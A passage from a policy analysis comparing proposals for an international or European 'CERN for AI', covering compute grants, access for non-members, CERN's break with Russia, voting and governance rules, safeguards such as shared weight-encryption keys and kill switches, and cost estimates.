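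The grants are also too small for frontier models. Granted lists a maximum of 339,000 GPU hours a month per project on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, which is equivalent to about 460 chips running day and night. Over a year, that amounts to roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of what GPT-4 needed. According to the same listing, demand was so high that neither MareNostrum nor LUMI, a Finnish machine, was accepting new projects on its AI chips. By January 2026, EuroHPC JU had spread its computing time across 2,334 projects in about four years (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Petropoulos and colleagues consider the AI Factories useful for start-ups and academics, but too small and scattered to build frontier models.

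The MAGIC treaty would require EuroHPC to refuse the same project, because it would use seven times the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring even for a Fast Lane project, which would use only about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. To a safety advocate, four working days would be little time to assess the danger.

EuroHPC restricts access by country. For its older machines, it lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Tunisia, Israel and Ukraine but not Canada, Japan, the United States or China. The planned AI "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 advanced chips, about the size LAION wanted, but they may be less open to the rest of the world than LAION proposed. When EuroHPC JU (2026) invited bids for them in July, it promised computing time to users resident in its participating states. The rules summarised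 by the Council of the EU also include safeguards against outside companies in the consortia that build the gigafactories.

### What outsiders receive

Most countries would not be founding members of any of these laboratories. Depending on the laboratory, they would receive anything from a file they can keep permanently to a service that someone else can switch off.

| Proposal | What outsiders receive | Condition | Can the laboratory take it back? |
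|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's facility | Open models, and computer access for researchers | None for the models | It can end computer access but cannot recall the models |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics' moonshot | No specific promise | Not specified | Not specified |
| CFG blueprint | Open models at first; later, services from licensed firms or the laboratory; places in some programmes | Payment for services; security rules for programmes | Everything except models it has already published |
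| MAGIC | A share of discoveries and profits | Signing the treaty, which is open to all | Future discoveries and profits |
| Intelsat for AGI | Equity, a share of profits, restricted paid access to models, trade in AI products and a promise to respect their sovereignty | Staying in good standing | Yes |

MacAskill's offer is the most specific. He would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. The founders would hold 67% and pay for it, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

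If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, the 10% shared among 185 countries outside the founding group would come to $100 billion. Those countries have 7.4 billion people, so this is less than $15 a person. The equal shares would also favour small countries, with Iceland getting about $700 for each inhabitant and Nigeria about $8. Dividing the money by population alone would be fairer to people, but it would give small countries almost no reason to cooperate, and some of them might be willing to host a rival's data centre.

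Access to AI may matter more than a share of the profit. If AI does most economically useful work, a country will depend on it much as it depends on electricity, and a small dividend won't make up for losing access. MacAskill would let countries in good standing buy access to models, but the members would decide which models and who was in good standing. He intends this to discourage theft and secret training runs, and it probably would. But because outsiders' access would depend on the members' decisions, they wouldn't have the independence that LAION wants for them.

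Once a hospital in Peru has downloaded a model with open weights, nobody can take it away because Peru's government has quarrelled with Washington. But a laboratory that releases the weights of its best model can no longer use access to it to reward good behaviour. MAGIC's early medical discoveries might avoid some of this trade-off, because a cure can't be withdrawn once it has been shared. The trade-off would return when MAGIC began to make money from general-purpose models.

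### How CERN broke with Russia and Belarus

CERN recently had to decide what happens to scientific access when relations between governments break down. Russia had observer status and a cooperation agreement under which its institutes contributed money and expertise to CERN's experiments, but it was never a member.

On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, CERN Courier reported. The Council also halted exchanges of funds, materials and personnel with Russia and Belarus, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. But existing scientific work could continue. In June the Council announced that it planned to let both countries' agreements lapse in 2024. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's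 director-general, described this as "leaving the door ajar" for future collaboration, quoted in Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*.

The war continued, and in December 2023 the Council confirmed its decision. These agreements last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia. Three days after the vote, Russian participants received a letter saying that any contracts running beyond November would end automatically, according to Meduza (2024). CERN estimated that the break would affect about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes, according to Dawn (2024). Around 15 Belarusians had already lost access.

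CERN cut ties based on institution rather than nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could continue working with it. It also made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow, which Physics Today (2024) described as a focus of both hope and controversy.

Scientific access partly survived, and it ended slowly. Russian institutes had 33 months between the invasion and the final break, which gave some of their scientists time to find another employer. CERN could wait because it publishes its results, so a physicist who stayed another year took home little that Russia couldn't read anyway. A laboratory with secret models would have to act within days. It might also exclude people for their nationality or family ties, since MAGIC's monitoring would cover personal connections.

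CERN's experiments also continued without Russia, as the 500 scientists were only about 4% of its visiting researchers. But if the United States and China founded MAGIC together and then fell out over Taiwan, MAGIC would lose half its leadership and probably the ban. The departing scientists would know much of what MAGIC had learned, and non-compete clauses would do little to stop them from continuing the work at home if their government wanted it.

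## Who decides, and by what votes

The CERN Council makes decisions such as ending cooperation with Russia and Belarus, and each member state has one vote, however much it pays. An AI laboratory run by several governments would need a similar body to settle their disagreements. The proposals differ on how much a member's voting power should depend on its financial contribution and on who should have a seat.

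### From equal votes to votes by investment

Most decisions at CERN need only a simple majority, though the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. CERN's convention sets a higher bar for important matters:

- The budget needs two-thirds of the states that vote.
- Appointing or dismissing the Director-General, approving a new programme and setting the scale of contributions need two-thirds of all member states.
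- Admitting a new member or amending the convention needs every member state.

Appointing a Director-General takes the votes of two-thirds of CERN's member states, now 17 of 25, so any nine can block an appointment, even the nine that pay least. The largest payers have some protection because the Council can cap the share of a programme's yearly cost that any one state pays. Once the cap is set, any state in the programme can veto a change to it.

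Equal votes are easier to accept in physics than they would be in AI. A state that loses a vote at CERN can still read the results, and it can leave a programme it dislikes. If a joint AI project published a dangerous model, a government that had voted against publication would face the consequences even if it left the project.

An AI laboratory could choose any point between equal votes and votes by investment. If c is a country's share of the investment, n is the number of members and w is the weight given to money, the country's share of the votes is:

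v = w × c + (1 − w) / n

At CERN, each member state has one vote, regardless of how much it contributes. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", a sketch of a US-led project, allocates votes by equity, most of which countries buy, so a country's votes depend almost entirely on its investment. In their blueprint for a European laboratory, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighting votes "partly" by investment, but don't give a figure. If half the votes were allocated by investment and half were split equally among all 33 countries they name as founders, a country that paid 20% of the cost would have 11.5% of the votes, and one that paid 0.1% would have about 1.6%.

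LAION's petition is much vaguer. It calls for democratically elected institutions in the participating countries to oversee the facility, with little further detail. Either a committee of national parliaments or the European Parliament would fit that description. The two might well disagree about whether to publish a model, and the petition includes no voting rule to settle the matter.

### A treaty or an EU body

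CAIRNE wants its laboratory to have CERN's legal form as well as its name. Hoos and Irgens call on a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to commit to a laboratory modelled on CERN, which would make it a treaty organisation independent of industry and the European Commission. The plan doesn't require the whole EU to agree, which makes it more realistic.

Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to carry out research programmes. One example is EuroHPC, which allocates time on Europe's supercomputers.

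| | Treaty organisation | Joint Undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | Governments that sign and ratify a treaty | The Council of the EU, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Speed | CERN took over two and a half years from the first agreement to the convention's entry into force | EuroHPC was operational ten months after the proposal |
| Hiring | Members write their own rules | It can set its own pay, but EuroHPC chose more restrictive conditions |
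| Private money | Members decide; CERN may accept gifts | Allowed, and companies may even sit on the board |
| Who can change the rules | At CERN, all members must agree | The EU's institutions, by amending the regulation |

The Joint Undertaking's clearest advantage is speed, but governments can also start a treaty organisation before they have settled everything. They did this with the original Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model. International negotiations began after August 1962, governments signed interim agreements in 1964, and the first satellite went up in 1965, according to Forethought. Governments negotiated and ratified the definitive agreements between 1969 and 1973, when Intelsat was already running.

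The choice of legal form matters less for hiring than it seems to, because either form would let a laboratory recruit well if its members wanted it to. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that a Joint Undertaking may pay competitive salaries, but that EuroHPC chose to restrict its hiring and impose nationality requirements. They cite EU auditors, who found in a report on 2023 that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. They also trace its administrative problems to unclear governance, and want a new laboratory's rules to specify which hiring decisions belong to the board and which to the Executive Director.

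A treaty does better on independence than a Joint Undertaking. The EU could change a Joint Undertaking's rules over the objections of Britain, Switzerland or Canada, all of which the blueprint wants as founding members. These countries could bargain for safeguards but would have no vote in the institutions that amend the regulation. A treaty like CERN's would give each of them a veto over changes to the rules.

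The choice of legal form also depends on what the laboratory is for. The Centre for Future Generations commissioned a comparison of six existing models from The Good Lobby, an advocacy organisation. The comparison's requirements included a quick start, company funding and the freedom to develop commercial products. A Joint Undertaking fits these well. Hoos and Irgens would reject at least the requirement for company funding, since they want only public money. Without that requirement, much of the case against a treaty disappears.

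### A board of politicians and two boards of experts

Under the blueprint, a Member Representative Board would have final control. Each country would nominate one political representative, and the other members would have to approve that person by a supermajority. Companies could advise but not vote.

Petropoulos and colleagues prefer politicians to scientists or industry leaders because AI is becoming more political. A board that looked neutral, they argue, would invite influence through the back door. At CERN, by custom, each state sends a scientist as well as a government representative. The blueprint instead gives the politicians two independent boards of experts:

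- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and publish parts of its audits without management's interference. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on building larger models and releasing them. It would help write the laboratory's safety rules and audit how well the staff followed them.

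The politicians would decide strategy, including major releases, and would appoint the Executive Director, whom they could replace. The Executive Director would choose the other directors and run the laboratory day to day without the politicians' involvement. This division follows the European Space Agency's and should stop a minister from steering research grants towards companies in their own country.

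It is less clear who would act in an emergency. Management would report to the politicians every quarter, and a model might show a dangerous ability the week after a report arrived. The Executive Director could presumably stop the training run, but would have the most to lose from stopping it. The blueprint proposes a Responsible Governance Plan, which would fix in advance what happens when models reach certain levels of ability. For instance, a very powerful model might trigger extra approvals before release. This is sensible, because governments would otherwise be inventing procedures under great pressure, but the blueprint leaves the triggers to be worked out later.

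The Scaling and Deployment Board's experts would help write the safety rules, share responsibility with the Director of Security for daily compliance, and then audit the result, so they would partly be auditing themselves. The Mission Alignment Board could do that audit instead, if it had enough technical expertise.

Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest that the European Commission could have a seat as a tie-breaker. Exact ties would be very rare with partly weighted votes, so the Commission would more often use the seat to get information and express its views than to cast a deciding vote. Hoos and Irgens would probably object even to this limited role.

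### What the United States could decide alone

MacAskill's sketch for Forethought gives the founders 67% of the equity, with 52% going to the United States and 15% to the other eight combined. Another 10% goes free to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Votes are allocated by equity, but companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes, so the United States could make these decisions alone and block any proposal.

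Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main text, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Whether the United States could reach two-thirds of the votes alone depends on who else votes. The table assumes that only shares with voting rights count towards the total.

| Who votes | Equity that votes | US share of the vote | Equity the US needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
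| Everyone, with countries buying the whole 23% | 100% | 52% | 14.7 points |
| Founders and countries that buy the whole 23%, but not holders of the free 10% | 90% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Founders and holders of the free 10%, because companies own the 23% or nobody has bought it yet | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | None |

In the first case, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67% of the votes, just over the 66.7% they need. If the eight had equal stakes and one refused, the remaining founders would fall short at 65.1%. The United States could then look for votes among the other 33%, so one founder's refusal would not necessarily block a decision.

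The last two cases are more worrying for the other members because they don't require anything unusual to happen. MacAskill would sell the 23% in stages, so most of it would be unsold when the project started, and large companies might buy much of it later. The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself.

If unsold and company shares counted towards the total, the United States would always need 14.7 points from others. But if only founders were voting, a major decision would then require the agreement of all eight founders besides the United States. The treaty would have to specify which shares count, because that choice determines whether America's partners have too little power or each has a veto.

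Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the project's board of governors. A country that received its equity from the free 10% would have invested nothing, so it would probably have no seat. New Zealand might not have one either, despite being a founder, if the eight paid in proportion to the size of their economies.

The founders' rule is therefore a much more important protection than the two-thirds vote. There are nine founders, so six would have to agree to a major decision, and any four, such as Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could block it. But MacAskill's draft treaty, in the appendix, leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could sometimes amend the treaty by itself.

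### Which decisions count as major

MacAskill's list of major decisions is fairly long. It includes:

- which company develops the models;
- the constraints on the values the models are trained to follow, which should prevent loyalty to any one country or person;
- when to deploy a model or publish its weights;
- whether to hand intellectual property to a company;
- whether a country is in good standing, and whether to exclude a potential member;
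- enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty.

The project would also need a two-thirds vote for its "responsible scaling policy", which would presumably set safety conditions for building more capable models.

The list doesn't include starting, enlarging or pausing a training run, or changing the limit on training outside the project. The United States could make these decisions alone unless the scaling policy covered them. MacAskill wants the project largely because it could pause at a critical moment, so it is odd that the other founders might have no say in that decision. They could stop the release of a finished model, but some of the danger arises before release.

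Requiring a two-thirds majority makes it harder to deploy a model, which errs on the side of caution, but it also makes it harder to enforce the rules. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any action against itself. The treaty could fix this by denying a vote to a country accused of breaking the rules, although the United States might then refuse to sign.

### Whether American control would be temporary

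The original Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. According to Forethought's history, fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not stop it.

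The members rarely needed these rules, because they made most decisions unanimously. In 1973 the definitive agreements capped the American share at 40%, and the American company COMSAT lost its role as manager. The United States gave up its dominant position, as it had expected to.

MacAskill copies this approach with his interim treaty, but its members could wait up to five years after AGI arrives to agree on a permanent arrangement. In 1973 the United States still needed other countries to use the satellites and build ground stations, but five years after AGI it might not need its partners for much. The partners would do better to renegotiate before AGI arrives, while the United States still depends on them for chips.

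### Guards against a takeover by the host

Votes matter only while the host country respects them. Half of the computing power in MacAskill's project would be in the United States, so American officials could in principle seize those data centres and ignore the other founders. Forethought proposes two safeguards.

The first is to encrypt the weights so that they can be unlocked only if two-thirds of the founders agree. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method that would work roughly like this:

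1. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a very large number, s.
2. It chooses five other numbers at random and uses them to draw a curve: f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.
3. It gives each of the nine founders one point on the curve, then destroys its own copy of the key.
4. Any six points determine the whole curve, so six founders can work out f(0), which is s. Five founders learn nothing, because their points fit every possible key equally well.

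(The last step holds because the arithmetic wraps around, as hours do on a clock.)

Secret sharing would protect a stored copy of the weights well. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them from the machines. Chips that keep data encrypted while they work would help, but the host would have plenty of time and expertise to attack them. Secret sharing therefore protects the other founders best before the project starts using a model, when the host is least tempted to seize it.

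The second safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre, accessible to the leaders of all the founding countries. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could use it alone. If one could, New Zealand's prime minister could stop a project worth trillions of dollars, and might face enormous pressure from anyone who wanted it stopped. If several leaders had to act together, soldiers might reach the data centre before they used the switch.

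An ordinary off switch also has to receive a signal, which the host could block. It would be safer if the machines ran only while enough founders kept sending permission, similar to one of the chip features in Belfield's plan. Cutting the connection would then shut the machines down, though a determined host might eventually modify the hardware.

MacAskill concedes in Forethought's newsletter version that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. He passes on a milder suggestion from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. This would be easier to agree on but would deter much less. If each founder owned the chips on its own territory, the other founders could destroy half of the computing power, and the United States would keep the other half and perhaps the model weights.

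### One project or many companies

Even if the safeguards worked, a single project would concentrate an unusual amount of power. Competing companies can poach each other's customers and staff, and an employee who objects to one company's plans can go to another. The main checks on a monopoly are the ones its members build into it.

MacAskill gives two reasons to think a coalition of democracies would build good ones. Each country would fear losing power to the others and demand protection. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

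The second reason fits badly with his own voting rules. If each leader had one vote, a majority would need the median leader's support. But if the United States has 52% of the votes, no majority is possible without it. So for ordinary decisions, members would rely on the character of the American president, as they would with an American national project. The argument works better for major decisions, provided the founders' rule is in the treaty.

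MacAskill has also become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that software improvements alone would produce only a muted intelligence explosion, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to align AI with human aims. If he is right, the project would improve safety less while still concentrating power just as much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rival model, open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares (summarised in Algon, 2025, *Open Global Investment*). Bostrom thinks this would be easier to set up than a new international organisation because it relies on property rights that courts already protect. It would also give foreign governments a stake in the project's success, and so less reason to compete with or sabotage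 it.

In a summary of Bostrom's work, Algon rates the concentration of power as low with one company, very low with several, medium for an Intelsat-style project and high for a CERN for AGI. Many of these ratings are Algon's own rather than Bostrom's. The low rating for one company is hard to accept, because Algon also describes the host government and the company's leaders as being in control. Thousands of small shareholders may share a company's profits without having much influence over it.

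The version with several companies answers the objection better, but it is fairly similar to what exists today and would do little about the competition that leads safety advocates to want a joint project. Bostrom himself accepts that a pause would suit a different kind of proposal.

Bostrom's model also shares a problem with MacAskill's, in that the host government could nationalise the company. Bostrom replies that this makes his model less likely to happen, not less desirable, and that investors still trust the United States enough to buy its bonds. But the American government has a strong reason to pay its debts, because it wants to borrow again. It would have less reason to respect foreigners' shares in an AGI company if it thought national security was at stake.

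Wei Dai objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for having increased the risk of human extinction. Bostrom would rather address this through moral praise and blame, though he says the model is also compatible with higher taxes. A public project would avoid some of this problem, but MacAskill's version would avoid less because it would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do the work.

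### Governments and their citizens

Even if votes were balanced between governments, citizens might have little control over the project. Under the blueprint, voters elect a parliament, which usually chooses a government, which nominates a representative, who holds one of more than thirty seats. Voters rarely change governments over a single issue, and few would do so over their country's vote on an AI laboratory's release policy.

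Petropoulos and colleagues want the public to hold representatives responsible for strategic decisions, and they complain that many institutions account for every small expense but don't explain their big choices. Yet their Member Representative Board would have no formal external oversight, only an obligation to serve the citizens of all the member countries. The other members would also have to approve each representative, so they could reject the nominee of a newly elected government that wanted to change direction.

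MacAskill's sketch has the same gap. Governments would hold the kill switches and the parts of the key, so these would protect one government from another. If the leaders of the founding countries agreed to use AGI against their own critics, these safeguards would not stop them. His treaty promises countries in good standing that nobody will use AI to persecute people on their own soil, but enforcing that promise is a major decision, which the United States could block.

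Bostrom's model would let people take part directly by buying shares. Their influence would be proportional to their wealth, so a billionaire in Lagos might have more say than the rest of the city. Many people could not afford a share and would still depend on their governments to buy some for them.

LAION is right to demand oversight by elected institutions, but it doesn't specify voting rules. Parliaments could question their country's representative before an important decision and publish how that person voted. This would be easy for a laboratory that released most of its work, but harder for MacAskill's project, because rivals would learn that a model existed from any public debate about whether to deploy it.

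## What it would cost, and what the EU has funded

The European proposals differ widely in cost. In LAION's 2023 petition, Schuhmann and colleagues asked for at least 100,000 AI accelerators rather than a sum of money. Later that year, CLAIRE and euRobotics called for €100 billion of public funding for their moonshot between 2024 and 2029. The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that its laboratory would need €30–35 billion over three years, most of it to buy and house 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Each superchip contains two accelerators, so the Centre's total would be 400,000, four times LAION's minimum.

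| Proposal | Total | Per year | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's facility | Roughly €6 billion for chips and buildings (see below) | Not specified | At least 100,000 |
| CLAIRE and euRobotics' moonshot | €100 billion over six years | €16.7 billion | Not specified |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | €30–35 billion over three years | €10–11.7 billion | 400,000 |

The €6 billion figure for LAION is based on the Centre's prices. The Centre expected to spend €24.5 billion on chips, the network between them and buildings, or about €61,000 per chip. The LAION figure is only a rough estimate because the petition is older than these chips, and it excludes staff and electricity costs.

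CLAIRE and euRobotics proposed spending €100 billion over six years, three of which have already passed. By their count, the annual €16.7 billion is about 10% of the EU's budget, 12 times CERN's and 73% of NASA's. They don't explain what the money would buy, so it is hard to say whether €100 billion is too much or too little.

The Centre's estimate is easier to check. Its main figure of €31.5 billion consists of:

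- €13 billion for the superchips;
- €5 billion for the network;
- €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling;
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each;
- €1.5 billion for electricity;
- €1 billion for other running costs.

The electricity figure looks too high. The Centre assumes 470 megawatts of equipment in use 80% of the time, a quarter more power for cooling and other overheads, and a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, three years of electricity would cost just under €0.9 billion. Even at twice that price, electricity would be a small part of the budget. Connecting a data centre to the grid is a bigger problem than the cost of the electricity.

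American companies spend far more. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), Anthropic pays its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent the Colossus cluster. That is $15 billion a year, more than the Centre's whole laboratory would cost and not far short of the moonshot's yearly budget. (A euro is worth somewhat more than a dollar, but not enough to change these comparisons.) Abecassis and colleagues cite a forecast that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than fifteen times the moonshot's yearly budget.

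The gap in total spending is larger than the gap in research spending, because American companies buy many of their chips to serve customers, as Leicht points out, and a new laboratory would have hardly any customers at first.

### What mid-sized countries could pool

Abecassis and colleagues argue in their blueprint that bridge powers can still catch up by pooling their resources. Training a model costs the same for one country as for twenty, so the members could pay for it once and share the result. Each country will pay for its own use either way, because the cost of running a model rises with the number of users.

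They acknowledge that these countries are far behind, putting the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In a count from October 2025, American clusters had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, Chinese clusters had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. Even pooled, those six countries' computing power would be about 7% of the American total, so the plan depends mostly on machines that nobody has built yet.

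Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading machines and training runs as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues start from the costs of xAI's Grok models and assume that the cost of a leading training run rises by a factor of 2.4 each year and the cost of a cluster by a factor of 1.9. The training figures exclude salaries. A developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and its next cluster. They warn that the method is unreliable, and other forecasts they cite are much higher. Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026.

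On these projections, a coalition could afford to reach the frontier once, but staying there would be much harder. A leading run in 2028 would cost less than half of the moonshot's budget for one year. If the same growth continued for two more years, a leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, and the cluster about $74 billion. Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned machines could probably produce frontier models in the next few years, but that members would probably have to invest significantly more to keep up.

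Their timetable has already slipped. They counted on Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips; Alice Recoque, a French machine, in 2026; and five AI "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Jupiter is running and ranks among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. Alice Recoque will now arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU has not yet chosen who will build the Gigafactories.

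Members would also have to get machines in different countries to work together. Chips constantly exchange data during a large training run, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that long distances between them waste a lot of computing power. The Centre would therefore allow at most five campuses. Abecassis and colleagues also want few main sites, but they expect concentrating the computing to bring only a marginal advantage. If the Centre is right, most members would pay for a laboratory without hosting any of it, which would make the money harder to raise.

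According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "call home" many of them with good salaries and an inspiring project. But the count includes people who left decades ago and have families in California, and people from countries that might never join the project. The ranking is also based on citations, and a highly cited professor may never have managed a large training run. The Centre reports that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13% leave for the United States.

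Data may be easier to pool. Most of the data developers train on is public, but they also pay experts large sums to label and correct examples. Members could split that cost and add data from their own governments and industries.

Abecassis and colleagues would fund many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs, some of them on methods the companies have neglected, rather than try to match the companies' supply of chips. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the leading models while spending less. They also expect strong demand for reliable AI, because a bank or a hospital needs to trust a system before using it widely. Countries with good courts and data protection might win that trust more easily than a foreign company.

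Demand for reliability is a better argument than the one about talent, since a customer might accept a slightly weaker model in exchange for more control. However, American companies want the same customers, and good courts don't make a model more accurate. The laboratory would still have to work out how to build a reliable system before a richer competitor did.

### Leicht's $500 billion version

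Abecassis and colleagues say their partnership would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because members would still gain skilled people, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks such a laboratory would be pointless unless it reached the frontier. He wrote after American export controls shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and, as a side effect, cut off allied countries.

He argues that European countries should build either a true frontier laboratory or none. If the United States keeps the best models to itself, and those models are decisive for the economy and for war, a European laboratory that trails by a few months won't help, partly because it can't copy models it can't access. If the United States keeps selling access, European countries would do better to buy it and spend their money on using AI well.

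Leicht estimates that a true frontier laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in fairly secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as cheaper electricity for industry and money for host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI industry | $25 billion |
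| Taking over public supercomputers and renting chips until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and the grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. Two of his figures look doubtful, though neither changes the total much. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, more than twice what they would cost even at the top of his pay range of $5–8 million a year. His $3 billion for electricity would run data centres of 5–6 gigawatts for only about a year at the Centre's price.

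The project would cost $125 billion a year. That is around two-thirds of the EU budget, based on figures from CLAIRE and euRobotics. However, Leicht proposes sharing the cost with Canada and Australia and having national treasuries pay most of it.

In 2024, the Centre thought 400,000 chips would make its laboratory competitive by 2026. Two years later, Leicht wants more than seven times as many, partly because he wants to copy the American companies' approach and the Centre does not, but also because budgets for catching up go out of date quickly.

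They disagree even more about pay. Leicht allows $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million a year each, well over five times the Centre's average. He wants people who already work at frontier laboratories because they know unpublished methods. The project could not offer them shares that might rise sharply in value, so it would have to pay them in cash. A laboratory that pursued new methods could hire more academics and pay them less.

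The Centre also argues that the EU shouldn't try to beat American companies at their own approach, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential research. Instead, it proposes three to ten research programmes to pursue new methods. One might try to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits, and another might study the patterns inside models that determine what they do.

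Leicht thinks bets like these are unlikely to succeed, and that if a better method exists, a company with more chips will probably find it first. The Centre's reasoning partly supports him. The Centre expects any promising method to need a lot of computing power before it produces a competitive model, so American companies might make better use of a European discovery than Europe could. That would be a good result for someone who mainly wants safer AI, but it wouldn't make Europe less dependent.

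Access to chips is the greatest weakness of Leicht's plan. He expects the United States to consider blocking sales to a project that openly aims to rival its best models. He proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would threaten to withhold things the American industry needs, such as the Dutch machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. He admits that this strategy is very risky and would use up some of the members' best leverage. Another problem is that the project would have to rent AI agents from its competitors, since agents already do much of the work at leading laboratories.

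Leicht is less worried about electricity, because members could spread the data centres among places with power to spare, such as Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal, and France. He also notes that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. But an average data centre in Poland takes about 49 months, including about 25 months of waiting for decisions, appeals and approvals, according to an industry association quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI*. At that pace, a data centre started on the first day would open just after Leicht's four years were over.

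Leicht's dilemma leaves out the cases in between. When Anthropic suspended its models for several weeks, a European model a few months behind would have been a useful replacement. Governments might also want one as insurance, or to get a better price from American suppliers. Leicht grants that such models can be useful and would encourage private companies to build them, but not through a large joint project. He expects governments to keep managing their dependence through access deals rather than pay for his own version, and offers the essay partly to show what the alternative would cost.

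### What the EU has launched

The European Commission has launched three programmes that people connect with a CERN for AI: the AI Factories, the AI Gigafactories and RAISE.

The AI Factories, which allocate time on supercomputers, are the furthest along. In 2024 the Commission announced €800 million for them over three years, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Microsoft was then spending $19 billion a quarter on data centres. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the network had 19 sites, 13 smaller branches and 12 supercomputers.

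The AI Gigafactories would be much larger. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited companies, public bodies and investors to bid for up to seven of them. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) sets out the funding, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the chip counts.

| | Up to four medium sites | Up to three large sites |
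|---|---|---|
| Chips when complete | At least 75,000 each | At least 100,000 each |
| EU money in phase one | Up to €100 million each | Up to €200 million each |
| EU money in phase two | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |

If all seven go ahead, the EU will pay up to €5 billion and the member states will match it. The Commission hopes this €10 billion will attract another €20 billion from private investors.

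Together the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips, 50% more than the Centre wanted, but nobody would use them all for one purpose. Open Future explains that the public contribution is a guarantee to buy computing time from the consortia, so governments would not own the chips.

The budget also looks tight. At the Centre's price of about €61,000 per chip, including the network and buildings, 600,000 chips would cost €37 billion, €7 billion more than the planned total. Leicht's prices are higher.

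Only about €1 billion of the EU's money is certain so far, the cost of phase one if all seven sites receive the maximum. The other €4 billion depends on the long-term EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. Planned public support was previously €20 billion, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*, so it has halved.

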